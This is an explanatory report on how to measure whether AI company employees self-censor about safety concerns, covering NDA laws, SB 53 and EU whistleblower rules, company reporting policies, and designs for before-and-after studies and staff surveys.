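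Here there were such events. The same states passed other reforms against harassment at about the same time, including new training and limits on forced arbitration, and these may have made workplaces better and raised ratings. Sockin and colleagues handled this with a third comparison. The other reforms applied to all industries, while the NDA laws mattered most where NDAs were common. In the table, the reforms appear to have raised ratings by 0.04 in industries where NDAs are rare. Subtracting that from −0.06 gives −0.10, the triple-difference estimate. (The actual study used the share of workers with NDAs in each industry, from 41% in construction to 70% in professional services, rather than two groups.)

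In the triple-difference analysis of about 3.7 million reviews, ratings fell by 0.16 stars, or roughly 5%, in an industry with average NDA use. Trends before the laws were mostly parallel. In a simple difference-in-differences analysis of industries with many NDAs, ratings fell by only about 1%, as one would expect if the other reforms offset part of the effect.

The journal version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), has slightly larger figures. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), ratings fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more about their employers' drawbacks but no more about the good points. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details such as their job titles (by about 20% in the 2022 draft). This is the best sign that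 fear had fallen, since people who had kept quiet only because speaking seemed futile would have had no reason to hide those details.

Other researchers have found effects on more serious kinds of speech. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) reports that whistleblowers prompted significantly more federal workplace safety inspections after states restricted NDAs. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found more news about the affected companies, with a more negative tone.

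These studies cannot fully separate the effect of the contracts from other changes. The laws also banned retaliation, and some people may have spoken up for that reason. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of their effect to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety and other working conditions improved after such laws. If so, people complained more even though they had less to complain about, and the ratings understate how much more freely they spoke. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that startups hired fewer women, so the laws also affected who was there to speak.

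The direction of the effect should carry over to AI companies better than its size, because a Glassdoor review is anonymous and takes minutes, while a report to a regulator could end a career. The laws also concern unlawful conduct, so California's, which was in force throughout 2024, would not have given a former OpenAI employee the right to criticise a safety test that was rushed but legal.

### What the rules cover in December 2026

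California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed, had defined employees more broadly.

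A company may not punish these "covered employees" for reporting a danger or violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can deal with it, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises that threshold as too high.

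The second ground may prove more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the engineer's company promised two weeks of testing in its published framework and stopped after three days, it may have broken the law, and she can report that without predicting 50 deaths. If the two weeks appear only in an internal document, she would still have to make that prediction. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including those outside the covered group, who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or a manager.

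A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through work. It also covers former staff and contractors and, under some conditions, people who go public. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself, and this protection is due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Transformer, the EU launched a secure tool in November 2025 for reporting concerns. But the concern must still be about a breach of EU law, and it is uncertain how much the directive would help an engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco.

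The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. The proposal would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, where it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned the government.

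| Rule | Status | Who and what it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff who manage critical safety risks; catastrophic danger or violations of the act | Other staff; lesser dangers; statements to the press |
| EU directive and AI Act | Cover for AI Act breaches due from August 2026 | People who report breaches they learn of through work | Dangers that breach no EU law; unclear reach outside Europe |
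| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a proposal | Staff who report substantial and specific dangers or violations | No protection until Congress passes it |

Congress could also weaken the state rules. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft would override them too. Whether either draft would remove SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on the final wording.

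### What companies have published

In October 2024, after the dispute over its NDAs, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. It published a revised version in January 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the policy bans retaliation and lets staff report to government agencies. The company also says that a hotline it opened in April 2024 accepts anonymous reports at any hour. Staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

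In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked five companies about their whistleblowing policies. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, and that whoever handles reports can investigate senior managers independently. xAI's policy covered only breaches of the law, but the other three also covered safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, such as losing control of a model. Google DeepMind promised a final outcome within 90 days, while OpenAI set no deadlines. OpenAI also said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements, but that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures.

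At that point Anthropic and xAI had not published their policies. Google DeepMind said its policy was public but pointed to Google's general code of conduct. Transformer counted OpenAI as the only major AI company to have published a whistleblowing policy. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second.

None of this measures whether staff trust the policies. A ban on retaliation reduces an engineer's estimate of *p*, the chance of a penalty, only if she believes the company will follow it, and she will probably pay more attention to what happened to colleagues who complained than to the policy. OpenAI's ban was in place in the autumn of 2026 when the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Staff who think, rightly or wrongly, that those dismissals were retaliation will trust the policy less. They may also notice that, as Transformer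 points out, OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute.

AIWI founder Karl Koch wants companies to publish statistics on how often staff use internal channels and what happens to each report. Such statistics would help, but they would have the same weakness as any count of warnings, so someone would still have to ask staff whether they trust the channels. OpenAI had not committed to publishing them by December 2025. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for more openness about internal channels.

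### Could the 2024 release serve as a natural experiment?

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes people's circumstances much as a researcher would. OpenAI's release of its former staff looks promising because it removed a penalty for hundreds of people on one known date. A researcher could count how many of them publicly criticised the company in the year before and the year after, and compare the change with that among former staff of other AI companies.

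One difficulty is the small number of people involved. Suppose that 10 of 500 former OpenAI staff criticised the company in the year before the release and 20 did so in the year after, while the comparison group had 10 critics in both years. The estimate would be that criticism doubled, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 6.4 times, so the data would be consistent with either a fall or a large rise.

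Other events in 2024 are a bigger problem. The leaders of the superalignment team resigned in the same month as the release, and in June 13 current and former AI company staff signed a letter demanding a right to warn the public. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported a complaint to the American financial regulator, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the same agreements. Each of these events gave former staff new reasons to criticise OpenAI, whatever they had signed. The publicity also made OpenAI unlikely to sue anyone, so people who were still bound probably felt safer too. And the people joining the group in the wave of departures that Goldman reported were unusually likely to be critics.

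A better design would rely on the agreements having protected only OpenAI. A researcher could collect what each former employee said about OpenAI and about other AI companies, before and after the release. A general increase in outspokenness could not explain a rise in criticism of OpenAI alone. The researcher would calculate the change in criticism of OpenAI minus the change for other companies, then subtract the same difference among commentators who had never worked at OpenAI, because the company gave everyone more to criticise that year. This is the triple difference again, with companies in place of industries. With so few people, the design could still detect only a large effect.

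Twelve former staff did criticize OpenAI in April 2025, in a brief they filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025). They filed the brief 11 months after the release, and the lawsuit had given them an occasion to speak, so the brief is weak evidence that the release led them to speak out.

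### Using SB 53 to compare staff within a company

SB 53 covers only some employees, so the others at each company serve as a comparison group. Both groups have the same leaders and hear the same news. If the law reduced fear, reports from covered employees should have risen more after January 2026 than reports from the others.

In a hypothetical company, 200 covered staff made 4 internal reports in the second half of 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026, while the other 1,800 staff made 9 and then 11. Reports per 100 people rose from 2 to 4 among covered staff and from 0.5 to about 0.6 among the rest, so the difference-in-differences is about 1.9 reports per 100 people. But even if the covered group's underlying reporting rate had not changed, 12 reports would split 8 to 4 or more unevenly about two times in five.

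The parallel trends assumption is also doubtful here, because covered staff report more often to begin with. If a scandal raised reports by half in both groups, covered staff would make 1 more report per 100 people and the others 0.25 more, and the method would overstate the law's effect by 0.75. Comparing percentage changes would avoid that error, but only if the scandal affected both groups by the same percentage. The October 2026 dismissals fell on safety staff, who probably took them more personally than engineers elsewhere in the company did.

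The line between covered and uncovered staff is also unclear. An engineer who helps test a model before release is probably covered, but a researcher who trains it and notices the same problem may not be, and neither may know whether they are. The researcher could ask the engineer to report it. If that happened often, reports from covered staff would rise even though nobody had become less afraid. Companies also changed their policies for all staff around the time the law took effect, as OpenAI did on 12 January.

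Official figures will not show whether SB 53 led to more safety reports. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of reports by covered employees, but there are no comparable totals from before the law or for other staff. The companies' own hotline records are a better source. OpenAI's hotline had been running for about 20 months when SB 53 took effect, so the company could already check whether safety reports rose afterwards and whether reports about other subjects rose too.

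## Self-censorship after a warning event: before-and-after studies

A warning event leads people to expect a penalty they had not expected before. Legislators wrote SB 53 to make speaking up safer, but OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 may have made it feel more dangerous to the staff who remained, whatever the company's reasons. Researchers have studied several warning events outside AI by recording what people did before and after, so the findings don't depend on people admitting they were afraid.

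### Measuring a fall against the earlier trend

Suppose that staff at one company wrote an average of 40 public posts a month about AI risk in the 12 months before a warning event and 28 a month in the 3 months after it. The drop of 12 would misstate the event's effect if posting had already been rising or falling. An interrupted time series analysis accounts for that trend by fitting a line to the earlier months, extending it past the event, and measuring the gap between the line and the actual number of posts.

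| Trend before the event | Projected monthly average | Actual monthly average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising by 1 post a month | 47.5 | 28 | 19.5 |
| Flat | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Falling by 1 post a month | 32.5 | 28 | 4.5 |

The usual equation does all of this at once:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D*ₜ + β₃(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ

*Y*ₜ is the number of posts in month *t*, *T* is the month of the event, and *D*ₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the immediate jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. If people become afraid at once and the fear then fades, β₂ is negative and β₃ is positive. If the fear spreads slowly as people hear about the event, β₂ is small and β₃ is negative.

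A before-and-after study assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the event. A comparison group that did not experience the event makes this assumption easier to check, as in difference-in-differences.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Reading the articles was legal, so if fear put readers off, it deterred lawful behaviour.

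Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. The interrupted time series showed a larger immediate drop, of more than 30% of the views in May 2013. But wars in Gaza had pushed up views of the article on Hamas to 0.9 million in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. When Penney left that article out, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. With the article included, the trend did not change significantly. Leaving it out is reasonable because its spikes have an obvious cause, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on that choice.

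Views of all English Wikipedia articles also dropped by 15% in June 2013, which leaves about 10 percentage points that might be specific to terrorism. Many students finish for the summer around then, and Penney's equation did not account for the time of year.

Penney added comparison groups. Views of the 30 terrorism articles most likely to worry readers fell by about 26%, while views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by about 19%. He noted that the second fall was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two falls differed. When he corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next, the falls became 25% and 7%, which made the contrast more convincing. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by only 2%.

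The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but pointed out that his counts of article views covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This shift could explain some of the later decline but would not easily explain a sudden drop in one month, so the evidence for an immediate effect is stronger than the evidence for a lasting one.

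Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already studied Google searches around the same date. They used 282 search terms in 11 countries and had independent raters score how sensitive each term was. Searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5%. As Penney notes, Google supplied only relative search volumes, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the study had no comparison group of users whom the news could not have reached. Some people may also have made the same searches on another search engine instead.

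Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported that Google searches recovered after a few months. Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, an anonymity browser, also found that people changed their behaviour immediately but soon reverted. Penney's downward trend suggests a longer-lasting effect. A study of AI company employees that stopped after three months could not settle how long the effect lasts among them.

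Self-reported changes in behaviour can differ from those inferred from traffic data. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 17% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used search engines "a great deal" or "somewhat". That is compatible with a 5% fall in sensitive searches, since someone can change search engines or delete their history without searching for anything less often.

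### Reminding people at random

A researcher who studies a news event cannot choose who hears the news. The communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided this problem with an experiment in January 2015, published in 2016. She recruited 255 American adults and randomly chose 121 of them to read a reminder that the National Security Agency monitors citizens' online activity. All the participants then saw a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State. They rated how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post on the subject, and said what they thought of the airstrikes and what they believed most Americans thought.

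Stoycheff found no detectable effect of the reminder on willingness to speak, either in the whole group or when she accounted only for whether people thought they were in the minority. She did find an effect when she also accounted for whether they considered surveillance justified. Among those who did, the reminder made people who felt outnumbered less willing to speak. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, people who merely tolerated surveillance showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

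This fits Penney's view that fear of standing out makes people conform. But the result depends on a combination of three factors in a fairly small sample, where chance can easily produce a pattern. Stoycheff assigned only the reminder at random, so supporters of surveillance may have reacted differently because of some other trait. Participants also reported what they would do about an invented post, and their jobs were not at risk.

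If the same pattern held at an AI company, the staff who self-censored after a dismissal might be those who thought the company was entitled to watch its employees. A researcher who looked only for resentment of management would miss them.

### Laws that reduced what they did not ban

Schauer argued that fear can also deter people from permitted acts that are close to forbidden ones. Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015), in *Measuring the Chilling Effect*, tested this with American abortion laws. Many states banned abortion late in pregnancy, either when the fetus could survive outside the womb or after a fixed number of weeks. The earliest limit in the study's data was 20 weeks, and they tested whether the laws also reduced abortions at 16 to 20 weeks, which the laws allowed.

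The main analysis covered 777 combinations of state and year, beginning in 1990. It compared each state with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes, the number of abortion providers and public opinion. The result comes from eight states that changed their laws during the period. After those changes, the share of abortions at 16 to 20 weeks fell by about 0.7 percentage points. A state with 400 abortions a year at that stage would have had about 321 after such a law. If doctors and patients had responded only to the text of the laws, the share should have risen, because later abortions would have disappeared from the total and some women would have gone to a doctor sooner.

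Publicity about the laws might have caused the fall by changing people's minds about abortion. Canes-Wrone and Dorf found that the effect was not confined to the years around a law's passage. They also looked at blocked laws and failed referendums, which brought publicity without a ban. The estimated fall was 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the laws themselves were responsible. But 0.35 is half the main effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of 0.1, so publicity could account for part of the result.

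The data could not show whether doctors or patients had held back, although the criminal penalties fell on doctors. Some women may have travelled to another state. The estimate is also probably less precise than it looks, because the statistical model treated all 777 observations as independent. Observations from the same state tend to be similar from year to year, and only eight states changed their laws.

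The design still has an advantage over the internet studies, because the law clearly separated prohibited acts from permitted ones, and Canes-Wrone and Dorf could count the permitted ones. If OpenAI's staff have shared fewer internal documents since the dismissals, the company may have deterred only what its rules properly forbid. A fall in posts about publicly available research would be much better evidence of a chilling effect.

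### Other reasons for a fall

Any study of AI staff would have to deal with the problems that affected the earlier studies:

- **Other news.** Wars in Gaza distorted the Wikipedia counts. Yoshua Bengio's call to leave frontier companies came a week after the first report of the dismissals, so posts by current staff could fall because worried people had resigned.
- **Fading interest.** The Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation probably made posts about risk unusually common in the months before the dismissals, and such posts would have become rarer anyway. A line fitted to those months would project a rise that was never going to last.
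- **Choice of topics.** A researcher who chooses topics after seeing the data can find a fall somewhere. Penney used an existing list and had 415 people rate the subjects. Even so, their average answer on whether they would avoid a subject if the government were watching was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly on the unlikely side.
- **Private channels.** A Wikipedia reader could look up the same subject elsewhere, and an engineer can move a discussion to an encrypted app or an account without her name. The public would hear less, even though she had not stopped speaking.

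The three months after the dismissals include Thanksgiving and Christmas, so a researcher should also compare them with the same months in earlier years.

### A study of the October 2026 dismissals

Chan reported that the three researchers feared OpenAI's internal and external statements about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak. They gave no figures for any change. As of early December 2026, only about two months have passed since the dismissals, so no published study can yet include even three months of data from after them.

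Three kinds of public activity would be worth counting, and each may fall for reasons other than fear:

| Outcome | How to count it | When a change might appear | Other reasons for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts about AI risk | Posts under staff members' own names on a fixed set of sites | Within days | People leave a site or lose interest |
| Papers written with outside evaluators | Papers with at least one author from the company and one from an evaluator | After several months | The company ends a partnership or delays approval |
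| Named comments to the press | Staff whom reporters quote by name on safety, leaving out official spokespeople | Within days | Reporters move on to another story |

Papers are a slow measure because most of those published in the winter of 2026 were started before the dismissals. They may still be the closest equivalent to abortions at 16 to 20 weeks. Work with an evaluator is legitimate, but it resembles the outside contact that preceded the dismissals, so frightened staff might give it up first. A count of new projects would show a change sooner, but only the company and the evaluators could make one.

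The researcher should write down the search terms and the date of the event before counting anything. The date is hard to choose because the first report of the dismissals, the researchers' letter and OpenAI's public reply to it were spread over nine days. If the company's own messages caused much of the chilling effect, as the three suspected, the drop might have come a week after the first news. The researcher could leave out the first half of October and start the later period after it.

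Other people should then sort the posts without seeing their dates or company names. They would separate posts about AI risk from posts about the dismissals, and posts that rely on public information from those that reveal internal information. Archiving must also begin before the event. A researcher who collects everything in January will miss older posts that nervous staff have since deleted, and will therefore undercount posts from the earlier months and underestimate the decline.

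#### Who should be in the comparison group

Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are an obvious but imperfect comparison group. They work on similar systems, and news about AI gives them similar reasons to post, but they also read about the dismissals. An engineer at Google DeepMind who talks to METR may wonder whether her own employer would react as OpenAI did, and she may want a job at OpenAI one day. If fear reduced posts by 30% at OpenAI and 10% elsewhere, the difference would be 20 percentage points, which would understate the effect at OpenAI by a third.

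Academics who write about AI risk could form a second comparison group, since no frontier company can fire them. If posts fell at every company but not among academics, fear may have spread across the industry. The researcher could also count OpenAI employees' posts on other subjects, such as programming or new products. If those posts also fell, that would suggest that people were busy or had left the site.

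#### When anger hides fear

Dismissals can make people angry as well as afraid. One colleague might post about safety for the first time in protest, while another who used to post every week might stop. The total number of posts might then hardly change, even though many people had stopped posting out of fear.

Tracking individuals can reveal changes that are hard to see in the total number of people posting. In an illustrative company, 40 people post about AI risk in a typical quarter. By the next quarter, 8 of them have usually stopped and 8 new people have started. After a dismissal, 18 stop and 15 start. The total falls only from 40 to 37, but 10 more people than usual have stopped and 7 more than usual have started. Researchers could then ask the 18 why they stopped, since some may have changed jobs or given up on posting as futile.

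Timing may also help separate anger from fear. Protest posts would probably be most common in the first few weeks and mention the dismissals, whereas fear might last until people saw a critic treated well. A study could therefore find more speech if it ended in October and less if it ended in March. Neither total would measure the chilling effect alone, because each would mix the effects of anger and fear.

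### How many posts would be enough

In the earlier illustration, posts fell from 40 a month over 12 months to 28 a month over 3 months. If each post is independent of the others, the variance of a monthly count is about equal to its average, and the standard error of the difference is

√(40/12 + 28/3) ≈ 3.56

The gap of 12 is about 3.4 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. If the true fall were this size, the study would have about 92% power at the usual 5% significance threshold.

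That calculation assumes the earlier trend was flat. If the researcher must estimate the trend from the same 12 months and project it forward, the standard error rises to about 5.3. The gap is then only 2.25 standard errors and the power is about 60%, even if the estimated trend is flat.

Posts are not independent either, because a few people write most of them. Suppose 20 of the 40 monthly posts come from people who each write one, and the other 20 come from two people who each write ten in a burst. The average post then belongs to a batch of 5.5, and if the batches are independent of one another, the variance is 5.5 times as large. With a flat trend, the standard error rises from 3.56 to 8.35, the gap shrinks to 1.4 standard errors and the power falls to about 30%. One of those two people could account for 10 of the 12 lost posts by stopping for reasons unrelated to the warning.

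A comparison group removes some bias but adds noise. If posts at other companies fell from 60 a month to 54, OpenAI's posts would have fallen by 22% relative to theirs. Even if posts were independent and trends were flat, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 42% fall to a 4% rise. With the bursts, it would run from a 60% fall to a 53% rise.

The researcher could reach 80% power with more data, such as three years of posts from before the dismissals and about 13 months from after them. This assumes that posts come in bursts, the trend is flat and there is no comparison group. By the end of those 13 months, other news would have given staff many new reasons to speak or keep quiet.

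Counting people instead of posts would take less work. In the example, 22 people post each month before the event. If that number also fell by 30%, to about 15, the gap would be 2.5 standard errors and the power about 70%, provided that people decided independently. They often don't, since one colleague's silence can influence another's. To see how much this matters, the researcher can run the same calculation on dozens of earlier dates with no warning event, and on each of the other companies. If gaps as large as OpenAI's turn up on one date in five, the fall after the dismissals is weak evidence that the dismissals had any effect.

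## Surveys of staff, and ways to make honest answers safe

A fall in public posts may show that people have gone quiet, but learning why requires asking them. Researchers have asked employees in other industries about silence for decades, and their findings help in deciding what to ask AI company staff.

### What employees elsewhere say about keeping quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They gave several kinds of reason:

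- 30% feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers.
- 27.5% feared damaging a relationship.
- 25% thought that speaking up would make no difference.
- 22.5% feared retaliation, such as losing their job or a promotion.

Participants cited futility about as often as fear of retaliation, and fear of a bad reputation more often than either. A survey that asked only about dismissal would have missed much of the fear. But with only 40 participants, the true share who thought speaking up was futile could be anywhere from about 13% to 41%, so the study is a better guide to which reasons exist than to how common they are. About three quarters also said colleagues knew of the same problem and felt unable to raise it.

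James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind this behaviour in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They began with nearly 200 interviews at a large high-technology company, then used surveys to test what they had found on people from other organisations. They identified five unspoken rules:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
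- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more often, even when Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known influences on silence. Employees can bring such beliefs from earlier jobs, so an engineer might censor herself at an AI company that has never punished anyone for speaking up. The rule about solid data could matter a lot in AI safety, where people often have to raise a concern before anyone can prove it.

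People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they do. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly correlated with intending to blow the whistle than with actually doing so. The surveys themselves may explain some of the gap, since people who answer questions about their ethics and their intentions in one sitting tend to make the answers match. Either way, asking staff what they did the last time they were worried is a safer measure than asking what they would do next time.

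### What AI company staff have told interviewers

The first large set of interviews predates the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had commissioned to write a report on AI and national security, spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). One person thought their employer was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their company could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon.

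Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that many of these people were wrestling with the likelihood that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. They may have feared that managers would shut them out as a penalty, or they may have judged that they could do more good by staying involved, which has little to do with fear. An interviewer could have separated the two by asking whether they would go public if they were certain to keep their place.

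More than two years later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Neither set of interviews shows what share of staff are worried, because people who agree to talk about their worries are more worried than average.

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another thought an official report was more likely to bring subtle, indirect consequences than dismissal. These remarks are useful for writing survey questions. For example, someone who expects to lose interesting projects might answer "no" to a question about "retaliation".

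### Two surveys of AI workers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey that Movchan Agency published in October 2026. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity.

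The 82% figure is weaker evidence of chilling effects at frontier AI companies than it seems. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of the few companies that train the most capable models. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. It also asked about silence and a particular reason for it together, so people who kept quiet because speaking seemed pointless could not answer accurately. "Yes" would misstate their reason, and "no" would hide their silence.

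AIWI's own survey, developed with Coventry University, is closer to what is needed. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

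An anonymous survey has to confirm that people work where they say they do without finding out who they are. AIWI describes four checks:

1. It recruits through routes that give it a first indication of who is likely to be responding.
2. It looks at how people move through the survey, for signs such as inconsistent navigation.
3. It asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer.
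4. It removes sets of answers that contradict themselves.

These checks should keep out most pranksters, but they would not stop someone who had recently left the company or a manager who wanted it to look good. Since the survey uses no cookies and records no IP addresses, AIWI may also have trouble detecting whether one person has answered twice. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may be compatible if the first refers only to data that could identify someone, but a nervous engineer who reads both could reasonably decide not to take the survey.

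Non-response is a bigger problem for a whistleblower organisation's survey than ineligible respondents. Staff with no worries have little reason to spend 15 minutes on it, the most frightened may not risk it, and others will never hear of it. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff respond, and 120 of them (60%) say they are afraid to raise concerns. The true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 800 is afraid, to 92%, if all of them are. Drawing a random sample from a full staff list and following up with the people selected can narrow that range, but only the company, or an outsider with its cooperation, could do this.

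AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, and respondents do not have to name their employer. This gives them one less reason to flatter or attack their employer. But it also means the report probably won't show whether staff at OpenAI became more afraid than staff elsewhere after the dismissals of October 2026.

### Questions that separate fear from futility

The wording of an invitation can bias a survey's results. The Institute for Classical Dialogue invited junior staff at AI safety organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, to take a four-minute survey about speaking up. Its post opened with the claims that rank is the strongest predictor of whether employees speak or censor themselves, and that silence in AI safety probably blocks a significant amount of information. Anyone who read that knew which answers the researcher expected, and people who had kept quiet about a concern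 were more likely to take the survey. An invitation to "a short survey about how your team handles technical concerns" would be less interesting but would bias the results less.

The survey should then establish whether the person had a worry before it mentions fear at all. The following questions would work for the engineer whose team cut two weeks of testing to three days:

1. In the past year, did you see anything at work that you thought might make a model less safe?
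2. Think of the most serious case. What did you do about it, and what would you have liked to do?
3. At the time, how likely did you think it was that speaking up would change anything?
4. How likely did you think it was that you would suffer for it, for example by losing your job, a project or a place in meetings?
5. Would you have spoken up, or gone further, if you had been certain that nobody would hold it against you?
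6. Would you have done so if you had been certain that managers would act on what you said?

The second question has to list every step on the ladder of actions, so that the survey also identifies people who took some steps but were too afraid to go further. The survey should also ask people who answer "no" to the first question whether they had doubts that they later dropped, and what changed their minds. Some will have dropped their doubts because they learned something reassuring, and others only because their colleagues seemed calm.

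Many surveys ask for the main reason for silence, but fear and futility are not alternatives. In the earlier model, either a lower chance of a penalty or a higher chance of success might be enough to make the engineer speak. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 200 staff had a worry, 20 of the 80 spoke up, and the other 60 answered the last two questions like this:

| Would have spoken if safe from penalties | Would have spoken if managers were sure to act | Number of staff |
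|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 15 |
| No | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| No | No | 15 |

Fear kept 25 people from acting, since the 15 in the top row and the 10 who answered "yes" twice would all have acted without it. In that case, 45 of the 80 worried staff would have acted, or 56% instead of the actual 25%. If the survey had asked for the main reason, those 10 people would have had to pick one, and the number held back by fear could have come out anywhere from 15 to 25.

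These answers are still guesses about what would have happened. People may overstate how brave they would have been, and some may say they were afraid rather than admit they didn't care enough. Asking about a specific past event limits these biases, but no wording removes them.

### Randomly varying who would learn of a report

An experiment depends less on people's ability to explain themselves. The researcher gives every participant the same short story about a test that ended after three days and asks how likely they would be to report it. In the story, the person in charge of the launch will receive the report in time to delay it. Half the participants read that the report will carry their own name, and half that it will not. Because the researcher assigns the versions at random, the two groups should start out, on average, equally worried and with the same view of their managers.

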